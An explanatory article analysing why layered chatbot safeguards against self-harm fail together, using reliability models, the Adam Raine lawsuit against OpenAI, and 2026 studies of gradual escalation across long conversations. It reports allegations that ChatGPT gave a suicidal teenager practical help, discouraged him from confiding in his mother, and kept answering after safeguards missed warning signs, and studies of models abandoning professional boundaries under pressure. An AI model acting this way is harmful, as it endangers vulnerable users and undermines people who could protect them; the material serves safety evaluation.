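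They illustrate the point with coins. Suppose two coins each come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent of the time under another, and that the two conditions are equally likely and always apply to both coins. Each coin then comes up tails half the time, so independence predicts two tails in 25 percent of tosses. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26 percent, although neither coin affects the other. Tails on one coin makes the second condition more likely, and therefore makes tails on the other coin more likely. In the same way, when one safeguard misses a conversation, it suggests that the conversation is a hard one, which the other safeguard is also more likely to miss. The beta-factor model assumes an event, such as a fire, that disables both safeguards, but their failures can be correlated without one.

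With coins the difference is small because the two conditions are so alike, but it can be much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of about 2 in 10,000, in which even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. Two such programs fail together roughly 145 times as often as independence predicts. A voting system would need seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

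### When the methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that come from different methods, so that an input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the extra term becomes a covariance:

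$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, about zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if each method works best where the other is weak. For an example of negative covariance, suppose the second coin is reversed, so that it comes up tails 60 percent of the time under the first condition and 40 percent under the second. Both coins still show tails half the time overall, but two tails now occur in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of tosses, which is better than the 25 percent expected under independence.

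Zavala and Huhns (2008) note that experiments with different procedures for finding software faults have produced results better than independence would predict. But methods count as different here only if different inputs are hard for them, and their labels don't reliably show this. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, many programs still failed on identical inputs after a change of company, model and programming language. Nogueira and colleagues had more success changing the model, and the pair of models whose failures overlapped least gained the most from voting.

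*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends both models to programs that improve through debugging. It examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to two classifiers if their teams work through the same list of missed conversations.

### Three layers and two kinds of conversation

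Dividing conversations into easy and hard ones, as in the earlier ten-layer example, makes it possible to calculate how much improving a single layer helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of dangerous conversations are easy because the user says plainly what is wrong, and that each of three safeguard layers misses 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, perhaps because they are very long, and each layer misses 80 percent of those. Within each group, the layers fail independently.

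Each layer's average miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.098$$

or 9.8 percent. Multiplying the three averages gives $0.098^3$, about 0.09 percent, or 9 missed conversations in 10,000. The true joint failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^3 + 0.1 \times 0.80^3 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5.1 percent. That is 512 conversations in 10,000, nearly all of them hard.

For the first two layers alone, Eckhardt and Lee's formula puts the probability that both miss the same input at $p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) = 0.0096 + 0.0548$, or 6.4 percent. The second layer therefore misses about 66 percent of what gets past the first.

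The table shows what happens when the company changes one of the three layers and leaves the others alone.

| The changed layer | Its average miss rate | Missed by all three, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change (misses 2% of easy, 80% of hard) | 9.8% | 512 |
| Half as many misses on easy conversations (1%, 80%) | 8.9% | 512 |
| Half as many misses on hard conversations (2%, 40%) | 5.8% | 256 |
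| Worse on easy, better on hard (10%, 40%) | 13.0% | 256 |
| Strong where the others are weak (10.3%, 5%) | 9.8% | 32 |

Halving one layer's misses on the hard conversations halves the total, but halving its misses on the easy ones changes almost nothing, because the other two layers were already catching nearly all of those. The fourth row shows how average scores could mislead anyone who buys safeguards by them. Its layer looks a third worse than the original, but the whole system misses half as many people. In the last row, the layer's average is the same as at the start, but its covariance with the other two is negative, and the joint failure rate falls to a sixteenth.

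Chatbot layers have an advantage over the programs in these experiments because one layer that catches the danger can be enough, without a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs make more than half of all programs fail, adding versions can make a majority vote *less* reliable. An extra chatbot layer that can only add a block or an alert cannot raise the joint failure rate in this way, though it can cause more false alarms.

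A company can use this only if it knows which conversations are hard and includes enough of them in its tests. If only 1 percent of the test conversations in this example were hard, each layer would have a miss rate of 2.8 percent, and multiplying those rates would give about 2 joint misses in 100,000 conversations. Half of the hard conversations would still get past every layer.

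## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: which safeguards worked and which did not

To learn whether safeguards fail together, you need to know how several of them responded to the same conversation. Companies rarely publish this, but a lawsuit can make some of it public. One of the most detailed accounts concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

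Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) blamed a defective design and missing warnings. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a longer *First Amended Complaint*, which added the claim that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm. The lawyers make their claims "upon information and belief" except where the parents have personal knowledge, so the statements below about OpenAI's systems are allegations unless OpenAI has confirmed them.

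Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and loss, and in December he first brought up suicide. The lawyers count four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, 2025, all of which he described to the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

### More than 100 referrals to help

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. If so, part of the trained refusal often worked.

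But a trained refusal should also withhold information that makes self-harm easier, and a count of referrals doesn't show whether it did. The lawyers at Edelson PC don't deny that there were referrals, but they say the model often gave no warning at all. They describe a pattern in which it gave detailed answers, sometimes with "perfunctory crisis resources" attached, and then carried on. In one exchange in March, the model at first resisted and offered crisis resources, then answered after one more message.

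Both accounts could be true. To judge this layer, you would need to know what share of the messages that warranted a referral or refusal got one, and you can't work that out from either side's count. The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, so a hundred referrals might cover about half of them, or far fewer if many referrals came at other moments. The lawyers also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many, but this proves little by itself because a referral to a suicide hotline would add to the total.

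Some of the alleged replies are worse than a missing referral. The lawyers quote replies in which the chatbot discouraged Adam from opening up to his mother and from leaving a sign that he hoped someone would notice. In one of them, it also offered to help him think about whom he might talk to. Adam's family was a safeguard outside OpenAI's software, and if the quotations are fair, the chatbot made that safeguard less likely to work. Engineers would call this a cascading failure rather than a common-cause failure.

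### 377 flagged messages

The text classifier seems to have done better. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the figures from the original complaint, and the amended version repeats them. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. Yet the lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have done so or sent the conversation to a human reviewer.

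If that is right, the response step failed, and a better classifier would only have produced more flags. In August 2025, OpenAI described the referral logic as "built into model behavior", so the model could have made all 100 referrals with the classifier switched off. The referrals are therefore not evidence that the flags had any effect.

The same August statement makes the alleged lack of intervention easier to believe. In it, OpenAI described human review only for users planning to harm others, and parental controls were still to come. At least some of these layers were therefore probably absent for a teenager who was a danger to himself. OpenAI also said that it had historically set one ideal behavior for all users, and had begun adding protections when it knew that a user was under 18. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded Adam's age as 16, so the product may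 have stored his age without using it to protect him.

How often OpenAI should have intervened depends on the threshold. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or less, and a company with millions of users could hardly send every such message to a reviewer. But a threshold of 90 percent would still have given OpenAI 23 chances to look. The chances that each of these flags was a false alarm shouldn't be multiplied together, because, like misses, false alarms can share a cause. A student writing an essay on suicide prevention might set off all 23. But a person reading the conversation could quickly tell that student from a user in crisis, which is a good reason to have someone read it.

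The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that puts the software's accuracy on self-harm content at up to 99.8 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector for rare events, because if one message in 500 were dangerous, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 percent accurate.

One reason to be careful with the 377 flags is that the family's own numbers are hard to reconcile. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, puts the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language at 1.6 percent in January, 11 percent in March and 17 percent in April. In March he had about 200 chats a day. If a "chat" is a message, March alone would contain about 680 messages with self-harm language, well above the 377 that the software flagged over the whole period. The lawyers may have counted words that the classifier was right to ignore. Otherwise, the classifier missed many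 such messages, and the text layer only partly succeeded even at detection.

The scores also may not be OpenAI's stored records. The lawyers present them as real-time monitoring, but OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the chat logs through it later. In that case, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI knew at the time.

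### The last photograph

Hours before he died, Adam sent a photograph of his preparations. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored it at 0 percent for self-harm risk. According to the quoted log, the model answered his practical questions about the picture instead of refusing, and also invited him to talk. This is a better candidate for a simultaneous failure than the flagged messages, because two safeguards failed on the same input at almost the same time.

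The lawyers contrast this score with earlier results, when OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified injuries in photographs. But perhaps the chatbot recognized those injuries and the separate image classifier never did. The lawyers attribute only the 0 percent score to the moderation software, and in one of the earlier exchanges they quote, the chatbot itself described a visible injury.

The two failures on the last night probably had different causes. A picture with no person or injury in it can look harmless to a classifier that scores it without the months of messages that came before. The model had some of that history, because its reply included a date that Adam had earlier given for his death, so missing context cannot explain why it kept answering.

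Letting the image classifier read the recent messages too would probably have caught this photograph, but a misleading conversation could then defeat both the classifier and the model. It might be better to keep one classifier that scores the picture alone and add another that reads the conversation.

Time spent on ChatGPT was a more independent signal. The lawyers allege that by March Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m. A safeguard based on hours of use would wrongly flag many teenagers who just stay up late, so it could justify only a mild response, such as a break or a check by a better-suited model.

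### Whether the failures were correlated

A single case can't establish that safeguard failures are correlated. Knight and Leveson needed a million test inputs and the failure rate of every program to show a correlation between program failures. The Raine case involves one user, and we know about it because of how it ended.

Raine's chat history does contain thousands of messages, so OpenAI could use it to run a small version of the experiment. It could list every reply the model should have withheld and count how many the output classifier also scored as acceptable. If the classifier let through, say, 60 percent of those replies but only 10 percent of a broad sample of harmful replies, the two layers would be failing together on this kind of conversation. If it let through about 10 percent of both, the layers would look independent here.

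The output classifier gets little attention in the lawsuit, though it may be where a joint failure is most likely. If OpenAI was automatically blocking replies in early 2025, and if the quoted replies are genuine, then two layers failed on each harmful reply, because the model wrote it and the classifier did not block it.

On the day the parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI published a statement admitting two weaknesses that could explain these failures, though the company did not name Adam. The weaknesses were safety training that degrades in long conversations and a classifier that underestimates severity. As an example of the first, OpenAI described a chatbot that correctly refers someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks the rules.

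These weaknesses have different causes and need different repairs. A threshold in the wrong place lets harmful replies through in short conversations as well as long ones. But the two weaknesses could still occur together. If a long, friendly exchange makes the model's worst replies sound gentle, that tone may also lower their scores. OpenAI did not discuss this possibility, and settling it would require tests that record both layers in long conversations.

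Edelson PC calls the explanation that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened over long conversations a distraction. The lawyers argue that Adam's logs often contain no warning even in the first exchange on a subject, so the safeguard never operated and couldn't have weakened. This is a good argument if the logs support it, but it is hard to square with their complaint that OpenAI tested GPT-4o mostly with single prompts and hid how much its safeguards weaken in longer exchanges. The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If length is the problem, OpenAI needs training that stays effective throughout a long conversation, but if the model gave harmful answers from the start, the fault lies in the training itself or in the rules behind it.

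OpenAI's reported progress doesn't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, reduced undesirable replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. That could still leave nearly three-quarters of those replies, and the figure is an average over many kinds of conversation.

### The written rules as a possible shared cause

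The amended complaint's main new claim is that, before Adam's death, OpenAI twice loosened the rules for how its models should behave to keep users engaged. OpenAI sets out these rules in a public document called the Model Spec, which replaced earlier guidelines in May 2024.

| Rules in force | Treatment of self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2024 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
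| From May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and give crisis resources; do not change or quit the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| From February 12, 2025 | Self-harm is missing from the list of disallowed content and comes under "take extra care in risky situations"; never change or quit the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm |

If the lawyers are right, this would be a common-cause failure of the kind Reason described in his work on organizations. A looser rule would weaken both the trained refusal and the output classifier, because they share a policy, and a rule against quitting the conversation removes one possible response to an alarm. A single edit could therefore weaken three layers, yet each layer would pass if tested on its own against the new rules.

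Edelson PC argues that every measure OpenAI has announced since the lawsuit, including parental controls and content filters, "operates downstream from this foundational choice". That is plausible for content filters but much less so for a message to a parent, which OpenAI could send whether or not the chatbot continues the conversation.

The record supports only part of the claim. The old rule was probably narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the lawyers describe. Its text covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a user who writes that they want to die isn't asking for such content. OpenAI also says that since early 2023 it had trained its models to respond to such users with supportive language, which is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal to discuss the subject.

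The February 2025 rules also did not permit the replies that the lawyers quote, so if ChatGPT gave Adam practical help, it broke the rules then in force. The amended complaint concedes that the ban on encouraging self-harm remained, although *News Alert* reported that OpenAI had downgraded it to an instruction to take care. *Time* reported that the document still had an instruction on self-harm, outside the list of disallowed content.

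The timing is also a problem. The lawyers point out that Adam's use rose steeply after the February change, but one user's history has no comparison group, and a teenager in growing distress might have written more under any rules. The lawyers also say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, which the February edit can't explain, though the May 2024 edit might. And publishing a new rule doesn't change a model until the company trains or instructs the model to follow it.

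The text classifier is also evidence that the rule changes did not weaken every safeguard. It flagged more messages in April than in December. Even if the model's refusals weakened, the classifier continued to detect self-harm after OpenAI removed the topic from its list of disallowed content.

These objections don't rule out a more modest version of the argument. The lawyers say that OpenAI's instructions conflicted because the model had to stay in the conversation, assume the user's best intentions and avoid asking users to clarify their intent, but also avoid enabling self-harm. Even if a ban remains in the document, the model can follow the conflicting rules instead. OpenAI could test this by giving the same conversations to versions of the model trained before and after each change.

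Restoring a flat refusal may not be the best remedy, because it could leave a suicidal user with no reply but "I can't answer that". According to the amended complaint, in September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a middle course in which ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the user needs, and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A model can also decline to give dangerous information without ending the conversation. People arguing over the rules often treat withholding the information and ending the conversation as the same decision.

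### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI told the court that Adam's death was a tragedy, but that a full reading of his chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Claims Journal reports that the company cited Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also quotes OpenAI as saying that in his last days and weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted.

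OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's argument that users must follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".

Whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death is a separate question from whether its safeguards worked. A classifier can miss a photograph without changing what happens next, and a jury could accept OpenAI's argument on causation and still find that several layers failed. Adam's suicidal thoughts went back years, as the lawyers' own excerpts also show, and this prior risk may help the company in court. But people with such a history are among those the safeguards most need to protect, and Adam had told the chatbot about his.

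The terms of use are a weak safeguard layer, though they may matter for legal responsibility. Their prohibition on self-harm is least likely to influence someone who is already suicidal, so its miss rate is presumably close to 1 in the conversations where the other layers are needed.

### The coordinated cases in California

The Raine lawsuit is now one of twelve California cases against OpenAI coordinated as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined them in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned. During the pause, the parties could not file motions to force the release of evidence, though they still had to discuss disputes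 over evidence already requested. This restriction matters for assessing the safeguards because OpenAI's internal records could show which thresholds it used and what followed each flag.

The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that their eight original cases involve the same product and the same version. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and that two involve minors. Records from several users of one version would be far better evidence than a single chat history, since they could show whether the same layers failed in the same order. But they couldn't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people whom the safeguards helped do not sue.

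In May 2026, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed several unsettled legal questions that could reach the appeals courts. One is whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law does not normally cover services and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

The litigation has spread beyond the twelve cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a related lawsuit continue alongside the state proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) recounts that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against the company in October. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families, including that of a 15-year-old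 boy from Lebanon, as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

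## Gradual escalation: tests of safeguards in long conversations

Adam Raine's distress, the length of his chats and ChatGPT's tone all changed over the same months, so his chat history can't show whether the safeguards weakened as his conversations grew longer or failed from the start. An experimenter can change one of these factors at a time, for example by putting the same warning signs in a single message or spreading them over twenty. Several research teams ran such tests in 2026, mostly with invented users.

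### How slow escalation gets past each layer

Suppose a student uses a chatbot most evenings for coursework. One night they mention that they are sleeping badly. Over the next two weeks they add that they have stopped going to lectures, can't face their friends, and have given away their bike. Anyone who had heard all four remarks would worry.

A classifier that scores one message at a time doesn't assess the four remarks together. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, since a classifier that flags a missed lecture will flag an enormous number of students. But the length of the conversation doesn't affect such a classifier, so it can detect a plain statement of intent as easily in the 300th message as in the first.

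The system prompt has nearly the opposite weakness. The model still receives the instruction to offer a crisis line and may also receive all of the student's earlier remarks. But the instruction is now a few hundred words at the start of a text that may be tens of thousands of words long, and all of that text influences the reply.

The trained refusal is part of the model, so the conversation can't bury it in the same way. Its weakness probably comes from its training examples. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Slow Drift of Support* that most safety evaluations and datasets focus on single or short exchanges. If a company's training examples are also short, the model has had little practice at changing course after a hundred friendly messages. Language models also tend to continue in the tone already set, and after a long chat about essays, another cheerful reply about essays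 fits that tone better than a question about suicide.

If these accounts are right, the layers should fail in different conversations:

| Conversation | Single-message classifier | System prompt | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with one plain statement near the end | Should detect it | Weaker | Weaker |
| Short, with warning signs spread out | Sees no pattern | Still close by | Has nothing explicit to react to |
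| Long, with warning signs spread out | Sees no pattern | Weaker | Weaker, with nothing explicit to react to |

### The same five remarks, together or apart

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested fairly short conversations in which signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse were spread out. They scripted 21 everyday messages from a user who wants help with tasks such as answering a friend and cooking from a nearly empty cupboard, then added five passing remarks that together suggest one of these problems. For depression, the remarks concerned sleep, appetite, motivation, concentration and withdrawal from other people.

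In one version, the user made all five remarks in message 21. In the other, the user made one remark in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers scored the model's reply to message 21 in both versions, so conversation length can't explain any difference between them.

Three support workers from a community mental health service in London helped write the remarks at three levels of severity, which gave nine scenarios. Two of them independently decided how strong a reply they expected in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. A reply met the standard if it was at least as strong as both of them expected. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the replies.

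| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks apart | Suggested any support, together | Suggested any support, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |

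GPT-5.5 put the user's safety before the task in 31 percent of conversations when the remarks appeared together, but in only one of 270 conversations when they were spread out. Grok 4.3 almost always acknowledged the distress in the first case but ignored it in 57 percent of conversations in the second. The support workers expected the same replies in both cases, except that one of them expected a milder reply to spread-out remarks in one scenario.

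The standard is demanding, so a 3 percent pass rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 ignored the other 97 percent of users. The 7,400 conversations repeat nine scenarios, using one script and one user's voice. The grading warrants some suspicion because a Claude model graded the test and two Claude models came first. However, one of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely with the grader.

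Peart and colleagues ran the models without a system prompt, so the failures can't be due to the company's instructions fading. They also left out classifiers, which limits what the test can show about joint failures. But a classifier that read only the remark "sorry slow, not sleeping well" would be unlikely to raise an alarm, so a single-message classifier and four of the six models would probably fail together in these conversations.

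### Having the history and using it

*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how models respond when they receive the whole conversation and when they receive only the latest message. The researchers wrote eight scripts in which a user's messages progress in five steps from vague distress to acute suicide risk, and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao (a Chinese chatbot) in three formats. In the first, each message opened a new chat, so the model received it alone, as a single-message classifier would. In the second, the researchers gathered all the user's messages so far into one prompt and asked the model to consider everything in it. The third was an ordinary conversation.

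Two trained raters, who didn't know which model had written which reply, judged whether each chatbot pointed the user to suitable real-world help in time. The chatbots did so in 10 of 24 cases with isolated messages, 12 in ordinary conversations, and 21 with gathered messages. Chatbots that had the conversation history therefore succeeded in two more cases than those given isolated messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the third message, where the first meaningful sign of suicide risk appeared, the chatbots had responded appropriately in one case with isolated messages, one in ordinary conversation, and 11 with gathered messages.

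Unlike the ordinary conversation, the gathered prompt put the evidence in one place, left out the chatbot's earlier replies, and told the model to use all the evidence. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which of these changes helped. The effect also varied widely between products. Across eight scripts, Doubao gave timely help in seven fewer with the ordinary conversation than with the gathered prompt, while ChatGPT did slightly better with the ordinary conversation.

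The gathered prompt also caused more false alarms. In four other scripts, the user was very distressed but not suicidal. The chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 22 percent of replies to gathered messages, compared with 12 percent for isolated messages and 18 percent in ordinary conversation. Each group had only 60 replies, so these figures are rough.

### What length does by itself

The best evidence on the effect of conversation length comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, and inserted them into transcripts of real psychotherapy and synthetic conversations after 0 to 200 turns. Then 49 models and eight clinicians classified each statement. The models acted as detectors rather than conversation partners,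 so the results apply to classifiers built on language models as well as to chatbots.

Every family of models got worse as the conversation before the statement grew longer, but the clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns. F1 is a score that counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns because they had started higher.

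The researchers tested the twelve best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns and varied the content of the earlier turns. That content explained the decline in performance better than length alone, and performance fell most in a hostile context meant to undermine the model's instructions. Restating the instructions typically recovered 89 percent of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts, but only 38 percent in the hostile context.

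This comparison helps distinguish the causes of the loss. In ordinary therapy talk, most of the loss seems to occur because the instructions are far back in the conversation, and a company can easily address that by repeating them. In the hostile context, most of the loss remained even when the instructions were repeated, so something in the earlier conversation must have made the model less likely to follow them.

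Cheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated patients. They recorded when each model first crossed a professional boundary, for example by guaranteeing that the patient would be fine or by acting as their doctor. On average, the first breach came at turn 9.21 when the patient followed a planned path, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's last reply and pushed harder at any sign of softening.

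Conversation length can't explain why the models gave way in half the time. The planned conversations don't isolate the effect of length either, because the patient's demands grew with every stage. The exact turn numbers deserve little weight because the same model, GPT-5.2, played the patient, chose the tactics and judged the breaches. The most common breach was a promise of certainty. An output classifier trained to find self-harm instructions isn't designed to catch a sentence like "you will definitely be fine".

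### One cause or three?

These results fit three mechanisms with a common trigger better than a single cause. Peart and colleagues found a large effect with no system prompt and no difference in length. Kalinich and colleagues found an effect of distance from the instructions, and restating the instructions mostly removed it. The problem with a single-message classifier is that it reads only one message at a time, which neither longer training conversations nor a repeated system prompt would change.

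Gradual escalation therefore resembles the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model more than it does the Browns Ferry fire. The result may be the same for the user, but for the company, repairing one layer can be enough to catch these conversations, even if the others still miss them.

The safeguards may still share a deeper cause of failure. Peart and colleagues suggest that AI companies have inherited mental health services' focus on acute crisis. A company can write the right reply to an explicit suicidal statement into a policy, test it and defend it in court. That is much harder to do for five remarks scattered through a chat about pasta. A policy that covers only explicit crises would leave the same gap in every layer. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It modeled its conversations on documented cases of harm, and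 54.8 percent of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when distress was still indirect. But the models also did badly at the most extreme stages, so waiting for explicit danger can't be the whole explanation.

Peart and colleagues also suggest that the difference may come from how companies weigh a user's welfare against the task. In its rules, OpenAI tells its models not to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. They propose running one model with two different system prompts, which would be a good start.

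### A model and a classifier on the same conversations

None of these studies shows how often a chatbot and its classifier fail together. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer, with an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has two systems that can respond to risk. The conversational model can offer crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier, which reads only the user's text, can show a banner with similar help.

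The researchers used a third system, a language model acting as a judge, to find conversations that might involve suicide or self-injury. It picked out 800, of which the classifier had flagged 456. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of these. Both systems missed the remaining three, which all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

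The model missed 3 of the 80 cases that got past the classifier, or just under 4 percent. This is the conditional miss rate in the multiplication rule, and it is encouragingly low. In one conversation, for example, a user explained a private shorthand for their level of risk and later used only the shorthand. The classifier didn't flag this, but the model interpreted it correctly and offered help.

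No one knows whether the two layers fail independently, because nobody reviewed the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged. If the model also missed about 4 percent of the real cases among those, the failures would look independent. If it missed almost none, the cases the classifier misses would also be harder than average for the model. The company already has the flagged conversations, and reviewing a few hundred of them could settle the question.

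The study's headline failure rate is 0.38 percent, or 3 out of 800. The 800 conversations include 264 in which psychologists found no risk of suicide or self-injury, so the 3 out of 80 is more informative. As a further check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's results. They found six real cases, and the model had responded to all six. The researchers conclude that joint failures probably affect less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. But the rate that matters to someone in danger is the miss rate among dangerous conversations, and six successes out of six are compatible with a miss rate as high as 46 percent.

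The audit's main weakness in testing gradual escalation is its use of a language model as the judge. The judge may well miss the same indirect signs as the chatbot, and the psychologists could see a conversation it missed only if that conversation was in the small random sample. The audit also didn't vary the length of the conversations or the way the signs appeared.

### Letting the classifier read everything

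One fix is to give the classifier the earlier messages too. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the health company Sword Health. A small classifier scores each new message together with everything before it, and a second model rechecks flagged messages to filter out false alarms, such as figures of speech. If the second model also flags the message, the system gives the chatbot specific guidance on how to respond.

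Five psychologists labeled 662 simulated conversations. The system detected 92 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. With the system on, the estimated share of responses that psychologists considered appropriate rose from 63 to 88 percent for GPT-5-chat and from 28 to 88 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. Part of that gain may come from putting new instructions next to the latest message, as in the experiment by Kalinich and colleagues.

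Areias and colleagues found no decline in detection with length, but they counted 19 turns or more as long, and the average conversation had about 14. Real users may write thousands of messages. The test conversations were also synthetic, and classifiers that read context can do much worse on text written by people. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 almost always ranked risky synthetic conversations above safe ones. On conversations written by people, it did so only about 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, stayed above 99 percent.

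A classifier that reads the whole conversation loses some independence, as the image classifier in the Raine case would have if it had read the whole conversation. In the Sword Health system, the chatbot also gets no guidance if either the classifier or the second model misses a case, so the second model reduces false alarms but can add misses.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A classifier that reads a whole conversation still misses warning signs from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes a partial remedy. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes safety summaries, which are "short, factual notes" about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the same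 update, it trained ChatGPT to take more account of warning signs that build up within one conversation.

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent when the subject was suicide or self-harm and by 16 percent when it was harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. The 50 percent improvement probably came more from the new training than from the summaries, because the summaries carry information from one chat to another.

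The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI didn't publish the absolute rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. Because no rate can exceed 100 percent, the earlier rate was at most two-thirds if the improvement is relative, or at most half if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT fell short in at least a third of these deliberately hard tests before the update.

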